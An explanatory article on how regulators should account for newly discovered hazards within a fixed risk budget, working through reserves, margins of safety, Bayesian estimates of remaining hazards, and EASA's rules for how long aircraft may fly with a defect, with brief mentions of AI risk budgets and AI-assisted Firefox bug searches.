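# Charging newly identified AI hazards to a reserve or to existing allocations

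## What is a risk budget, and what changes when an uncounted hazard is found?

A risk budget is a limit on the total risk from several sources, divided into a share for each. Regulators use one where no single source does intolerable harm but all of them together might, as when many factories discharge into one river or many different faults can bring down the same aircraft. If a source is left out of the budget, the shares can add up to the limit while the actual total is higher than the calculated one. When the missing source is found, whoever runs the budget has to decide where to count its risk and whether to reduce any existing share to make room for it.

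### The parts of the budget

As a sum, the budget looks like this:

total limit = sum of allocations + reserve + margin of safety

The total limit is the most risk that all sources combined may pose. An allocation is the share of that limit assigned to one known source, such as a factory, an aircraft fault or an AI developer. The regulator holds the reserve for hazards that nobody has yet identified. The margin of safety is an allowance for error, in case the known sources pose more risk than measured or the limit is too high. The allocations, reserve and margin must together fit within the limit, so a regulator can enlarge one only by shrinking another or raising the limit.

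Water regulation has the most developed version. Under the US Clean Water Act, a state must calculate a Total Maximum Daily Load (TMDL) for a polluted river or lake, which is the most of one pollutant that the water can receive and still meet its quality standards. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* gives the equation as TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS. The wasteload allocations (WLA) go to point sources such as sewage plants, the load allocations (LA) go to natural background and diffuse sources such as farm runoff, and MOS is the margin of safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* calls a TMDL "essentially a pollution budget" and notes that regulators still have to enforce it by writing the shares of factories and sewage plants into their permits.

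That equation has no reserve, but some states add one as a fourth term. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* gives the equation as TMDL = WLA + LA + MOS + RC, where RC stands for reserve capacity, and the 1986 rules of the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources defined the total load as the same four parts. This equation has the same form as the general budget above, but its reserve is for growth in new or expanding sources of a kind that regulators already know. The Oregon Administrative Rules, in *Establishing Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, describe reserve capacity as an allocation for "future growth and new or expanded sources".

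A growth reserve is a poor substitute for a reserve against unknown hazards. When a paper mill wants to open on a river, regulators can estimate its discharge in advance and refuse it a permit if the growth reserve is empty. An unidentified hazard is probably adding to the total already, and refusing it an allocation would not remove it. Regulators also expect to allocate the growth reserve, so it may be used up by the time an unknown hazard is found. Often there is no growth reserve to begin with. Wisconsin's rules set both reserve capacity and the margin of safety at zero unless a provision for a particular stretch of water said otherwise, and Oregon's agency may allocate no reserve capacity as long as it explains why.

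Regulators do not treat the margin of safety as a general reserve for unknown hazards, although the law requires it to "take into account any lack of knowledge", a phrase quoted in the conference paper *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*. For the EPA, the margin covers uncertainty about whether cuts in pollution will bring the water up to standard. Oregon's rule ties it to errors in estimating loads, modelling and monitoring. In *Third Party TMDLs*, a set of slides, the TMDL reviewer Werbach (2010) insisted that the margin is not temporary and that nobody can use it later for growth. Werbach's example divides a river's 100-pound capacity for a pollutant into 60 pounds for diffuse sources, 25 for point sources and 15 for the margin. Werbach reports that real margins have ranged from 5% to more than 40% of the load.

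A margin can also be implicit, meaning that the modellers make cautious assumptions instead of holding back a stated amount. An implicit margin never appears in the sum, so it is hard to tell how much of it a new discovery has used up. Planners also do not always keep the margin separate from reserve capacity. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* allows a stated margin to include reserve capacity for unknown population growth or for the effects of climate change, which is close to what Werbach ruled out. When one number covers both uncertainty and growth, a measurement error can use up capacity that planners were counting on for a growing town.

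Engineers who study rare, severe accidents have considered how to hold a reserve for hazards that nobody has identified. *Developing probabilistic safety performance margins for unknown and underappreciated risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) deals with spacecraft, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons. Designers of such systems rely mainly on models to show that they meet a safety limit, and a model contains only the hazards its builders thought of. A system's calculated risk can therefore be just under the limit while its real risk is above it. The remedy is to require a gap between the calculated risk and the limit, large enough to cover what the model has probably missed.

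Aviation's budget is an airworthiness target, a ceiling on how often aircraft systems may fail catastrophically per hour of flight. The British aviation authority worked one out for Concorde in the 1960s, and an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains the reasoning. The British authority assumed about one severe accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of these accidents to aircraft systems, and so set the target at one per 10 million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most one hundred catastrophic failure conditions (distinct ways for its systems to fail catastrophically) and gave each an equal share of the target, one per billion hours. A hundred shares use up the whole target. The scheme has no stated reserve, though an aircraft with fewer than a hundred of these conditions has some slack.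 The FAA still uses the one-in-a-billion figure, but it warns that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

AI has no comparable numerical budget in use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, as a stand-in for risk. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a budget for an AI system that is the sum of the maximum risks allowed for its datasets, hardware and models. Their sum has no reserve. They allow for further components, such as external tools, but because the total is a sum, adding a component with its own budget would raise the total unless somebody lowered the other budgets.

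### A budget of 100 units

In an invented example, a risk budget has 100 units, and each unit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe a year. The total limit is therefore a 1 in 1,000 chance a year. Three known sources hold allocations of 40, 25 and 15 units, and the regulator keeps the other 20 as a reserve. There is no separate margin of safety. The sources could be three chemical plants or three AI developers, though for AI the example is only an illustration.

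Adding the chances slightly overstates the total, because a year in which two sources both cause a catastrophe is counted twice, but the error is too small to matter at this scale. If the three sources are independent, the exact chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0004)(1 − 0.00025)(1 − 0.00015), or about 79.98 units instead of 80.

Now an investigation turns up a hazard of 8 units that was on nobody's list. If the three sources use their allocations in full, the actual risk from known sources is 88 units, where the accounts showed 80. It was very likely 88 the day before as well; the investigation corrected the accounts and left the danger where it was. If engineers can remove the hazard cheaply they should, and there is nothing left to charge to anyone. For the risk that remains, the regulator can respond in five ways:

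- Draw on the reserve: cover the 8 units from the reserve, which falls to 12, and leave the three allocations alone.
- Reopen allocations: cut the three shares by 8 units between them, from 80 to 72, and keep the reserve at 20.
- Tighten the limit: lower the total below 100, because the discovery shows that the old figure was too generous.
- Raise the target: add the hazard to the permitted total, which becomes 108, so that nobody has to cut.
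- Defer: leave the accounts as they are and wait for better evidence.

### Four kinds of discovery

The right response depends largely on what investigators find. Suppose several factories discharge zinc into a river under a budget like this one. Investigators might find a new kind of hazard, such as an unlisted abandoned mine that is leaking zinc into the water. They might find that a known hazard is larger than the regulator thought, because a listed factory's meter reads low and the factory discharges 50% more than it reports. They might find that the river has lost a safeguard, because a wetland that filtered every factory's discharge has dried out. Or biologists might learn that fish die at a lower concentration of zinc than the water standard assumed, which lowers the tolerable total even though the factories' discharges haven't changed.

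Only the mine clearly counts against the reserve. The regulator set the reserve aside for sources missing from the list, and the mine was one of them. The mine adds a definite amount to the total and gives no reason to doubt the figures used to set anyone else's share.

The margin of safety should cover the faulty meter's error, because it exists to absorb errors in measuring known sources. Where a budget has no margin, as in the 100-unit example, a regulator might be tempted to charge the error to the reserve. But a source that understated its own risk would then gain extra room, leaving less for undiscovered hazards, and the more it had understated, the more it would gain. This is one form of raiding, or spending the reserve on something other than its purpose. Benjamin and colleagues put "unknown and underappreciated" risks under one heading. This is reasonable for their question, which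 is whether a system meets its limit, because 8 missed units add the same amount to the true total whatever the reason they were missed. But a regulator who divides a limit among parties with an interest in low estimates also has to consider what those parties will do once they know that the reserve covers their mistakes.

A lost safeguard does more damage than either, because it can raise the risk behind every allocation at once. Suppose the three sources in the 100-unit example all rely on the same type of emergency shutdown. Everyone believed it stopped 90% of accidents, but it stops only 80%, so twice as many get through as expected. The sources allocated 40, 25 and 15 units really carry 80, 50 and 30, or 160 in total. That is 80 more than they were allocated, and a reserve of 20 would still leave 60 uncovered. Safety estimates that combine several systems carry a related danger, because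 they often assume that the systems fail independently. The FAA's guidance asks for specific studies to check this, including a search for shared errors in design, manufacturing and maintenance. If such an assumption turns out to be false, the allocations rest on bad figures, and the obvious place to look for a correction is in the allocations themselves.

When the tolerable total falls, there is no new hazard to charge. Suppose the limit in the example drops from 100 units to 85 while the sources still create 80. If the regulator leaves their allocations alone, the reserve absorbs the entire change, shrinking from 20 to 5 and leaving less room for surprises. Water rules allow the limit to be corrected. Oregon's agency may revise both the loading capacity (the amount of pollution the water can take) and the allocations in response to new information. Wisconsin's 1986 rules required a review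 of total loads at least every five years to account for changes in the streams and advances in modelling.

The line between a new hazard and an underestimated one is less firm than the zinc example suggests, because it depends on how the list of hazards was drawn up. The leaking mine is a known source that proved larger than expected if the list has a single entry for old industrial sites, but it is a new source if the list names each site. A regulator who wants to spend the reserve therefore has a reason to prefer narrow entries, while one who wants to protect it has a reason to prefer broad ones. With AI hazards, both could find entries to suit them, since the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from MIT, contains many that overlap, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Agreeing on what counts as a new entry is much easier before a discovery,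 when nobody knows whose allocation is at stake.

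## Which response keeps total risk within the limit?

In the 100-unit example, drawing on the reserve, reopening allocations and tightening the limit all keep the known risk below 100, but they leave different amounts of room for hazards that nobody has found yet. Raising the target or deferring results in the same actual risk as drawing on the reserve and changes only the accounts.

| Response to an 8-unit hazard | Three old allocations | Reserve in the accounts | Official limit | Known risk | Hidden risk that still fits under 100 |
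|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on the reserve | 80 | 12 | 100 | 88 | 12 |
| Reopen allocations | 72 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Tighten the limit to 90 | 62 | 20 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Raise the target | 80 | 20 | 108 | 88 | 12 |
| Defer | 80 | 20 | 100 | 88 | 12 |

If the regulator reopens the allocations and cuts all three in proportion, each source loses 10%, so 40, 25 and 15 become 36, 22.5 and 13.5. Tightening the limit to 90 requires a cut of 22.5%, because only 62 units remain for the sources after 20 for the reserve and 8 for the new hazard. In both cases the known risk stays at 88 until the sources actually reduce it, which is one reason aviation regulators set time limits on operating with a known defect.

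The limit was supposed to be the most risk that people should bear, and a new leak gives them no reason to bear more, even if its 8 units were there all along. Raising the target also permits later increases. If a 20-unit hazard turned up next, the accounts would balance at 108, and the actual risk would also be 108. Ten 8-unit discoveries handled this way would raise the limit to 180.

Deferring has a different fault, which is that the accounts still show 20 units free when only 12 are. Suppose a 15-unit hazard appears while the regulator is waiting for better evidence about the 8-unit one. The regulator covers the new hazard from the reserve and believes the known total is 95, when it is actually 103.

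### A hazard larger than the reserve

A newly identified hazard of 30 units would bring the known risk to 110, above the limit even if no other hazards were hidden. The regulator would have to both draw on the reserve and cut allocations, because emptying the reserve covers only 20 units. The sources would have to give up the other 10, a cut of 12.5%. This would bring the known risk down to exactly 100, so the next hazard of any size would push it over the limit.

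Keeping the whole reserve would mean taking all 30 units from the sources, a 37.5% cut that would leave them with 25, 15.6 and 9.4. A regulator could instead reduce the reserve to 10 units and cut the sources by 25%. If the regulator kept the whole reserve and also tightened the limit to 90, the three sources would have 40 units left, half of what they had. Spending heavily to reduce a hazard this large is worthwhile, since each unit engineers remove from it is one less to take from the sources.

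### What a discovery implies about hazards still hidden

Whether the 12 units left after the 8-unit draw are enough depends on the hazards nobody has found yet, and a discovery is evidence about those. Insurers have the same problem with the reserves they hold for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported. In 1973 the actuary White asked colleagues what an insurer should do when reported claims run 8% above expectation. It could shrink the reserve because claims seem to be arriving early, leave it alone because the excess may be chance, or increase it because the original expectation may have been too low. White thought each answer was reasonable but unsatisfactory without more investigation.

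In *Loss Development Using Credibility*, Brosius (1993) showed that each of White's answers is correct under particular assumptions about how claims arise. The mathematics also applies to hazards.

Suppose the regulator set a reserve of 20 units because it expected four hidden hazards of 5 units each. Investigators then run a search that has an even chance of finding each hazard, independently of the others. They expect to find two but find three. Charging these to the reserve uses 15 units and leaves 5. How much reserve does the regulator now need for the hazards that are still hidden?

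**If there were exactly four hazards,** one is left, and the regulator needs 5 units. The draw leaves exactly that.

**If the number of hazards was itself a matter of chance, with a known average of four,** the regulator needs 10 units. The usual model for such a count is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur when they have a fixed average rate. The chance of exactly n hazards is e^−4 × 4^n / n!. The chance that investigators find x hazards and miss m is the chance that x + m exist, multiplied by the chance that the search finds x of them:

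P(x found, m missed) = [e^−4 × 4^(x+m) / (x+m)!] × [(x+m)! / (x! m!)] × (1/2)^(x+m)

The (x+m)! terms cancel, and each 4 pairs with a 1/2 to make 2:

P(x found, m missed) = [e^−2 × 2^x / x!] × [e^−2 × 2^m / m!]

One bracket contains only x and the other only m, so the number found carries no information about the number missed. Statisticians call this Poisson thinning. The search misses two hazards on average, or 10 units, whether it finds three or none. Brosius works through an insurance example with the same numbers, where claims average four a year and each has an even chance of being reported by year end. The expected number of outstanding claims is two, however many have been reported. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) uses the same split for the defects that factory inspectors catch and miss.

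**If the regulator was unsure of the average,** finding three hazards is a reason to think that the average is higher than four. Let λ be the unknown average, and describe the regulator's initial beliefs by a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.5. Its mean is 2/0.5 = 4, the same as before, but it spreads over a wide range of values. The calculation multiplies the initial belief by the chance of finding three hazards at each value of λ:

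- The initial belief is proportional to λ × e^(−0.5λ).
- The search finds λ/2 hazards on average, so the chance of three finds is proportional to λ³ × e^(−0.5λ).
- The product is λ⁴ × e^(−λ), a gamma distribution with shape 5 and rate 1, whose mean is 5.

The search misses half of the hazards on average. That half is now 2.5 hazards, so the regulator needs 12.5 units. Brosius's formula, which is for claim counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, gives the same answer.

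The three models give these requirements for different numbers of finds:

| Hazards found | Reserve left after drawing | Needed if exactly four existed | Needed if the average was known | Needed if the average was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 15 short | impossible | 10 | 22.5 |

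The models give the same result when the search finds two hazards, the expected number, but different results when the count is unexpected. If the average is uncertain, finding seven hazards means that the regulator needs a larger reserve than it had before the search.

Subtracting each discovery from the reserve is therefore right only if the number of hazards was fixed and known in advance, which a regulator would rarely have grounds to believe. Brosius also tries a milder assumption, that managers are sure the number lies between two and six and think each value equally likely. After three finds, an average of 1.8 hazards remain, or about 9 units. That is much closer to the Poisson answer than to the 5 units left after drawing on the reserve. Brosius thought even this much confidence "probably reflects management psychology better than it reflects reality".

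Brosius's general test for which way the reserve should move amounts to asking whether the number of hazards found and the number missed tend to rise together. If they do, and the search finds unusually many, the regulator needs a larger reserve afterward than it had planned. If finding more means that fewer remain, as with a fixed stock, the reserve can be smaller.

All these requirements are averages. That is enough if the limit applies to the overall chance of catastrophe given what the regulator knows, because missed hazards add their average number times the risk of each to that chance. A regulator who wants to be confident that the hazards which actually exist fit under the limit needs a larger reserve. In the Poisson case, the 5 units left after drawing would be too little 59% of the time, and a reserve of 10 would be too little 32% of the time. Reducing the chance of a shortfall to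 below 5% would take 25 units.

### How good was the search?

All three models fix the share of hazards that the search finds at one half. If the regulator is unsure of that share, finding many hazards may mean only that the search worked better than expected. Robbin's *A Bayesian Credibility Formula for IBNR Counts* gives a formula that blends White's three answers according to which quantity is uncertain. When more claims are reported than expected, uncertainty about the total number of claims raises the estimated reserve, while uncertainty about how quickly claims are reported lowers it.

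Suppose the Poisson average is still four, but the regulator thinks the search is equally likely to find a quarter or three quarters of hazards. Three finds are much more probable with the better search, so they raise the probability that the search finds three quarters from 50% to 79%. The expected remainder falls from 10 units to about 7.

At the other extreme, an investigator could ignore prior expectations and divide the number of hazards found by the fraction that the search detects, as *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (2016) does in one estimate of the total bugs in a program. If the search detects half of all hazards, three finds imply six in total, so three remain unfound and the regulator needs 15 units. But this estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. For automated random tests with simple descriptions of what the program should do, the same work considers rates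 from 0.15 to 0.5. At 0.15, three finds imply 20 hazards, and the 17 still unfound would need 85 units.

The detection rate of a search cannot be estimated from that search alone, because a poor search of a dangerous system and a good search of a safer one can produce the same count. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* shows that two independent searches solve this, because the overlap between their findings indicates how much each misses. The estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of hazards both found. If two teams each find three hazards and two are the same, the estimate is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5, and the teams have already found four. If only one is the same, the estimate is nine, and they have found five. With counts this small, the estimate is very rough. It will also be too low if both teams use similar methods and so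 miss the same hazards.

A single search may find only a small share of existing hazards, as recent searches of the Firefox browser show. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes. A later search with a stronger model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 vulnerabilities. By November OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Most of these flaws were not new. The programmer Willison noted that Mozilla's monthly security fixes had jumped from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, and pointed to one bug that was 20 years old.

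Firefox may be running out of flaws, but the fall from 271 to 81 does not show that it is. The searches used different models, and Mozilla fixed the earlier finds, so the results have no overlap from which to estimate how many flaws both missed. Counts of published flaws are even harder to interpret. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that these counts are not a reliable measure of security on their own. Firefox now publishes a separate notice for each memory-safety flaw that its own staff find, instead of grouping them.

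Mozilla believes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argued that the supply is in practice unlimited, and recommended fast patching and resilient systems over trying to find the last flaw. Spring relies partly on Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding how programs will behave. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that anyone can certify a complex program as free of flaws, but it doesn't show how much risk the remaining flaws carry, which is what a risk budget needs. Even an endless series of hazards can have a small total risk if each hazard carries half the risk of the one before. For example, the sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never exceeds 10.

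Hazard size also matters in the 100-unit example. Suppose that two of the four expected hazards were 8 units each and two were 2 units each, so the total is still 20. If the search finds three quarters of the large ones and a quarter of the small ones, the Poisson remainder is 7 units instead of 10. If the large ones are harder to find and those proportions are reversed, the remainder is 13 units. A regulator should therefore want to know how well a search finds the largest hazards, which the number of finds doesn't show.

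### Drawing or cutting

The best argument for drawing on the reserve is that it exists to cover newly identified hazards. If the regulator cut allocations after every discovery to keep the reserve at 20, it would never use the reserve, and in practice the known risks would have a limit of 80. Each discovery would reduce the three sources' allocations, even though the regulator had already set them lower to create the reserve.

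The argument for cutting existing allocations is that the regulator will need the reserve for the next unknown hazard. Charging two hazards of 8 units each to the reserve would reduce it from 20 units to 4, and a third of the same size would leave the regulator 4 units short. It would then have to cut allocations anyway, perhaps in a hurry.

Which argument is better depends on how the hazard was found. A thorough search lowers the amount that probably remains, so the regulator can use some of the reserve. In the Poisson example, it can take 10 units from the reserve, the amount it expected the search to find, and should take the other 5 from the allocations. If the average is uncertain, it should take 7.5 from each. But if a walker happens to notice a leaking mine, nobody has searched the rest of the valley, and the Poisson estimate of what remains hidden hardly changes. The reserve should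 then stay close to 20, and the allocations should cover nearly all of the new hazard.

Experience with rockets gives only limited support for a shrinking reserve. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halved over about its first 40 flights, at a similar rate for the Space Shuttle and three older families of rocket. They recommend a margin that shrinks as operators discover problems. But the rockets became safer because engineers corrected each cause of failure once it appeared. A regulator who draws on the reserve accepts that the hazard will continue, so the total risk doesn't fall. Progress was also uneven. The Shuttle's estimated risk rose by about 80% after NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the orbiter.

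Correcting hazards also takes people and time. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security repairs took 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. When a team finds hazards faster than it repairs them, the unrepaired hazards belong in the known total.

### When to tighten the limit

An ordinary discovery is not a good reason to lower the total limit, because finding another source of risk doesn't change how much risk is tolerable. The new hazard already takes 8 units of the budget, so lowering the limit by 10 as well leaves 18 fewer units for everything else, although the regulator has found only 8 units of new risk.

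The case is much stronger when the discovery shows that a catastrophe would do more harm than assumed. Suppose investigators learn that an accident at any of three chemical plants would kill twice as many people as previously thought. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the regulator would have to halve the permitted chance of an accident, from 100 units to 50. The plants already hold 80 units, so they would be 30 over the new limit even if the regulator kept no reserve.

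A discovery can also show that the method of calculating risk misses much of it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, on which Challenger broke up, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. They estimate that the true risk of a nuclear reactor core melt at the time of an influential 1970s study was four to ten times what the study predicted. They suggest a margin of about four times the known risk for a new, complex system built under heavy schedule pressure, and a margin about equal to the known risk for a carefully developed system without new technology or much time pressure. They would drop the margin only after at least 125 uses had shown that the risk had levelled off.

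The reserve in the 100-unit example is a quarter of the known risk, which looks small compared with these figures. A margin equal to the known risk would leave 50 units for the three sources, and a margin of four times the known risk would leave only 20. The comparison isn't exact, because these margins also cover known hazards that analysts have underestimated, and most of the evidence comes from spaceflight.

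The regulator could respond to such evidence by lowering the limit or enlarging the reserve. At first, the choice makes no difference to the sources. A limit of 90 with a reserve of 20 and a limit of 100 with a reserve of 30 both leave them 62 units after the 8-unit hazard. Enlarging the reserve fits the situation better, because the doubt is about what the analysts have missed, not what people can tolerate. It is also easier to reverse, because the regulator can release units from the reserve once better evidence comes in, without having to argue that the public should accept a higher limit.

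### Hazards that share a cause

All of these totals add the risks of separate sources. If each share is correct, the total never understates the chance of at least one catastrophe, even if the sources are linked. Suppose every event that causes a catastrophe at the 25-unit source also causes one at the 40-unit source. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 40 units, so the total of 65 is an overestimate.

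The sum does not show how likely two catastrophes are in the same year. If those two sources are independent, the chance is 0.0004 × 0.00025, or one in 10 million. If they share a cause in the way just described, the chance is one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times as high, but the accounts still show 40 and 25. The difference matters when two catastrophes together are more than twice as bad as one, for instance because both plants depend on the same hospital.

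A common cause of failure can also make an individual share wrong. For example, a plant might have one emergency a year and two backup systems, each of which fails once in 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same emergency once in a million years, which is 0.1 units. If 1% of each system's failures come from a fault that disables both, the risk rises to about 1.1 units.

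Some hazards have no single source. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one organisation's software worked in metric units while another organisation entered thruster data in imperial ones. Either system would have worked if both organisations had used it. Benjamin and colleagues use the case to illustrate poor oversight of divided responsibilities. Banerjee and Raju's budget for AI systems adds up the risks of datasets, hardware and models without claiming that these components are independent. They include the effects of interactions in the components' shares, and suggest that a fuller version could list interactions separately where appropriate. A separate entry seems better for a newly identified interaction, because cutting a dataset's share may not reduce a danger that arises only when a particular model uses that dataset. A separate entry also shows that two parties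 have to act.

Shared causes also change how many hazards the regulator should expect to remain after a discovery. Suppose the four hidden hazards expected earlier would all come from a single design flaw, which has an even chance of existing. If it exists there are eight hazards, and otherwise there are none, so the expected number is still four. Finding even one hazard proves that the flaw exists, so after finding three the regulator knows that five remain. It now needs a reserve of 25 units, more than the 20 it started with. The three hazards already found take up another 15 units, which leaves 60 for the three sources.

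The same link can reduce the work needed to remedy the hazards. After foam damage destroyed the Shuttle Columbia, NASA began photographing the orbiter's surface in flight so that astronauts could repair serious damage. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this also protected crews against damage from micrometeoroids and orbital debris. If engineers can correct the design flaw in the example, they remove all eight hazards, including the five that nobody has found.

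## How does aviation pay for a defect found after certification?

Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to repair dangerous defects, so the main decision is how long aircraft may keep flying before a new defect is repaired. European guidance covers that period with a reserve, treating a quarter of an aircraft's permitted lifetime risk as an allowance for unforeseen defects and assuming there will be ten. If a defect adds as much risk as the whole airworthiness target, its repair can wait about six months on average. If it adds ten times as much, the repair can wait about three weeks.

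### A full share for each new condition

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same certification target for aircraft systems as the FAA and the same limit of one in a billion per hour for each catastrophic failure condition. According to EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, regulators "assumed, arbitrarily" that an aircraft has about a hundred of these conditions.

With this assumption, engineers don't have to add up every risk on the aircraft. The FAA recounts that the original Concorde standard limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions. The British authority found that sum impractical to check, so it set a fixed limit for each condition that engineers could check separately.

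As a result, a newly found condition doesn't lower the limits for the existing ones. If engineers discover a catastrophic failure condition that the original analysis missed, they have to show that it meets the same limit of one in a billion. An aircraft with 80 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would go from a total of 80 in a billion to 81, which is still within the target of 100. An aircraft with 100 would go to 101. In that case the regulator has in effect raised the target without deciding to, and it may never find out, because it assumed the number of conditions instead of counting them.

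One extra share adds only 1% to the target, so it does little harm if the new condition meets the ordinary limit. A defect hundreds of times more likely than one in a billion is harder to handle. EASA calls this an unsafe condition. Such a condition exists when service experience, analysis or tests show that a fatal event may occur, and nobody can show that its probability is within the certification limit. An aircraft can have an unsafe condition even if it complies with every airworthiness requirement.

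If the defect is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft, EASA must issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it. The directive specifies the affected aircraft, the required work and the time allowed. The reserve is a way of calculating that time.

### A quarter of a lifetime's risk

The calculation is in GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), EASA's guidance on correcting defects. Grounding every affected aircraft at once would minimize the added risk, but EASA also has a duty to the public that depends on air services, and under the guidance it should weigh the cost of interrupting them. EASA therefore needs to know how much extra risk is tolerable until the aircraft are repaired.

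Suppose an aircraft spent 10% of its life at ten times its normal risk. Its average risk would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times normal. EASA thought this increase might not be in the public interest and instead suggested an increase of one third over the basic design's risk. That splits the target into three quarters for the design and one quarter for unforeseen defects, because a quarter is one third of three quarters.

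EASA's example is a large airliner with a design life of 60,000 flight hours:

- At the target rate of 1 in 10 million per hour, the lifetime risk of an airworthiness catastrophe is 60 in 10,000.
- The basic design may use 45 in 10,000.
- Unforeseen defects may use the other 15 in 10,000.
- An aircraft might have ten such defects in its life, so each may use 1.5 in 10,000.

The figure of ten comes from an investigation that the guidance mentions but does not describe. At 3,000 flight hours a year, the aircraft's life is 20 years, so the assumption amounts to one serious defect every two years.

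The time allowed for a repair is the defect's allowance divided by the risk it adds per hour:

hours allowed = 0.00015 / added risk per hour

This formula produces EASA's "reaction table":

| Added chance of catastrophe per flight hour | Average flight hours before repair | Time at 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 | 12 months |
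| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 2 in 10 million | 750 | 3 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | Return to base |

The time allowed to fix a defect depends on the aircraft's assumed life. Slides published by AEC, a Spanish quality association, use 30,000 hours instead of 60,000. This halves the lifetime risk and, still assuming ten defects per aircraft, reduces the allowance for each defect to 7.5 in 100,000. A defect with a risk of 2 in 10 million per hour would then have to be fixed within an average of 375 hours.

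The formula also assumes that a defective part is equally likely to fail in every hour of use, which is wrong for parts that wear out. AEC's example is a piece of engine equipment whose failures follow a Weibull distribution, a standard model of ageing, with a shape parameter of 2.9. The chance of failure per hour is then proportional to age to the power of 1.9, so a part is about 14 times as likely to fail in its 400th hour as in its 100th. With a single average rate, mechanics would leave the oldest parts in service too long and replace new ones sooner than necessary. AEC keeps the same allowance but calculates the risk using a failure rate that rises with age.

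The reserve covers only the risk that remains after operators have done what they can in the meantime. EASA first looks for inspections, crew drills, route restrictions or other limits that reduce the danger. For example, a defect with a risk of 8 in 10 million per hour would have an allowance of about 188 hours. If inspections caught three quarters of the faulty parts before they failed, the remaining risk would be 2 in 10 million per hour and the allowance would be 750 hours.

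These times are maximums. EASA does not intend the table to justify a slower repair when a faster one is possible without high expense or disruption. Cost can influence the choice of repair programme, but only among programmes that stay within the risk target.

### Limits for one flight and for a fleet

A flight can be very dangerous even if the aircraft's average risk over its lifetime is low. A defect with a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of causing a catastrophe could remain for an hour and a half of flight without exceeding its allowance. The aircraft's lifetime risk would hardly change, but the passengers on that flight would face a thousand times the target rate.

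EASA therefore sets a ceiling of 2 in a million per hour, or 20 times the target. At that level the formula allows 75 hours, about nine days of normal use. The defect alone would add twice as much risk as all other causes of fatal accidents together, including operational ones. If the risk is higher, the aircraft must stop carrying passengers, though the authorities may permit a special flight to bring it back to base empty. The last row of the reaction table is useful only for such flights.

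A second limit applies to the whole affected fleet. If 100 aircraft each use their full allowance of 1.5 in 10,000, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.015. With 2,000 aircraft it is 0.3, even though no single aircraft has exceeded its allowance. EASA limits the figure to 0.1 for the repair period:

number of affected aircraft × added risk per hour × average hours before repair ≤ 0.1

If a defect gives each of 1,000 aircraft a 2 in 10 million chance of a catastrophe per flight hour, the reaction table allows 750 flight hours per aircraft to fix it. The expected number of catastrophes across the fleet in that time is 0.15, so the fleet limit cuts the time to 500 hours, or two months. In general, the fleet limit is stricter than the individual allowance when a defect affects more than about 667 aircraft.

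Both limits use the average time before repair. If mechanics work through the 1,000 aircraft at a steady pace and the average is 500 hours, the last one flies for about 1,000 hours with the defect. That aircraft's added risk is 2 in 10,000, more than the 1.5 in 10,000 meant for one defect. Starting with the aircraft that fly the most would reduce the total risk for the same amount of work.

EASA also forbids averaging a defect's risk over aircraft that don't have it. Suppose 50 aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 have parts from a bad batch, which add a risk of 4 in a million per hour to each. Averaged over the whole fleet, the added risk is 2 in 10 million per hour, for which the table would allow 750 hours. But the risk to the 50 aircraft is twice the ceiling, so they have to stop flying, and the other 950 can carry on.

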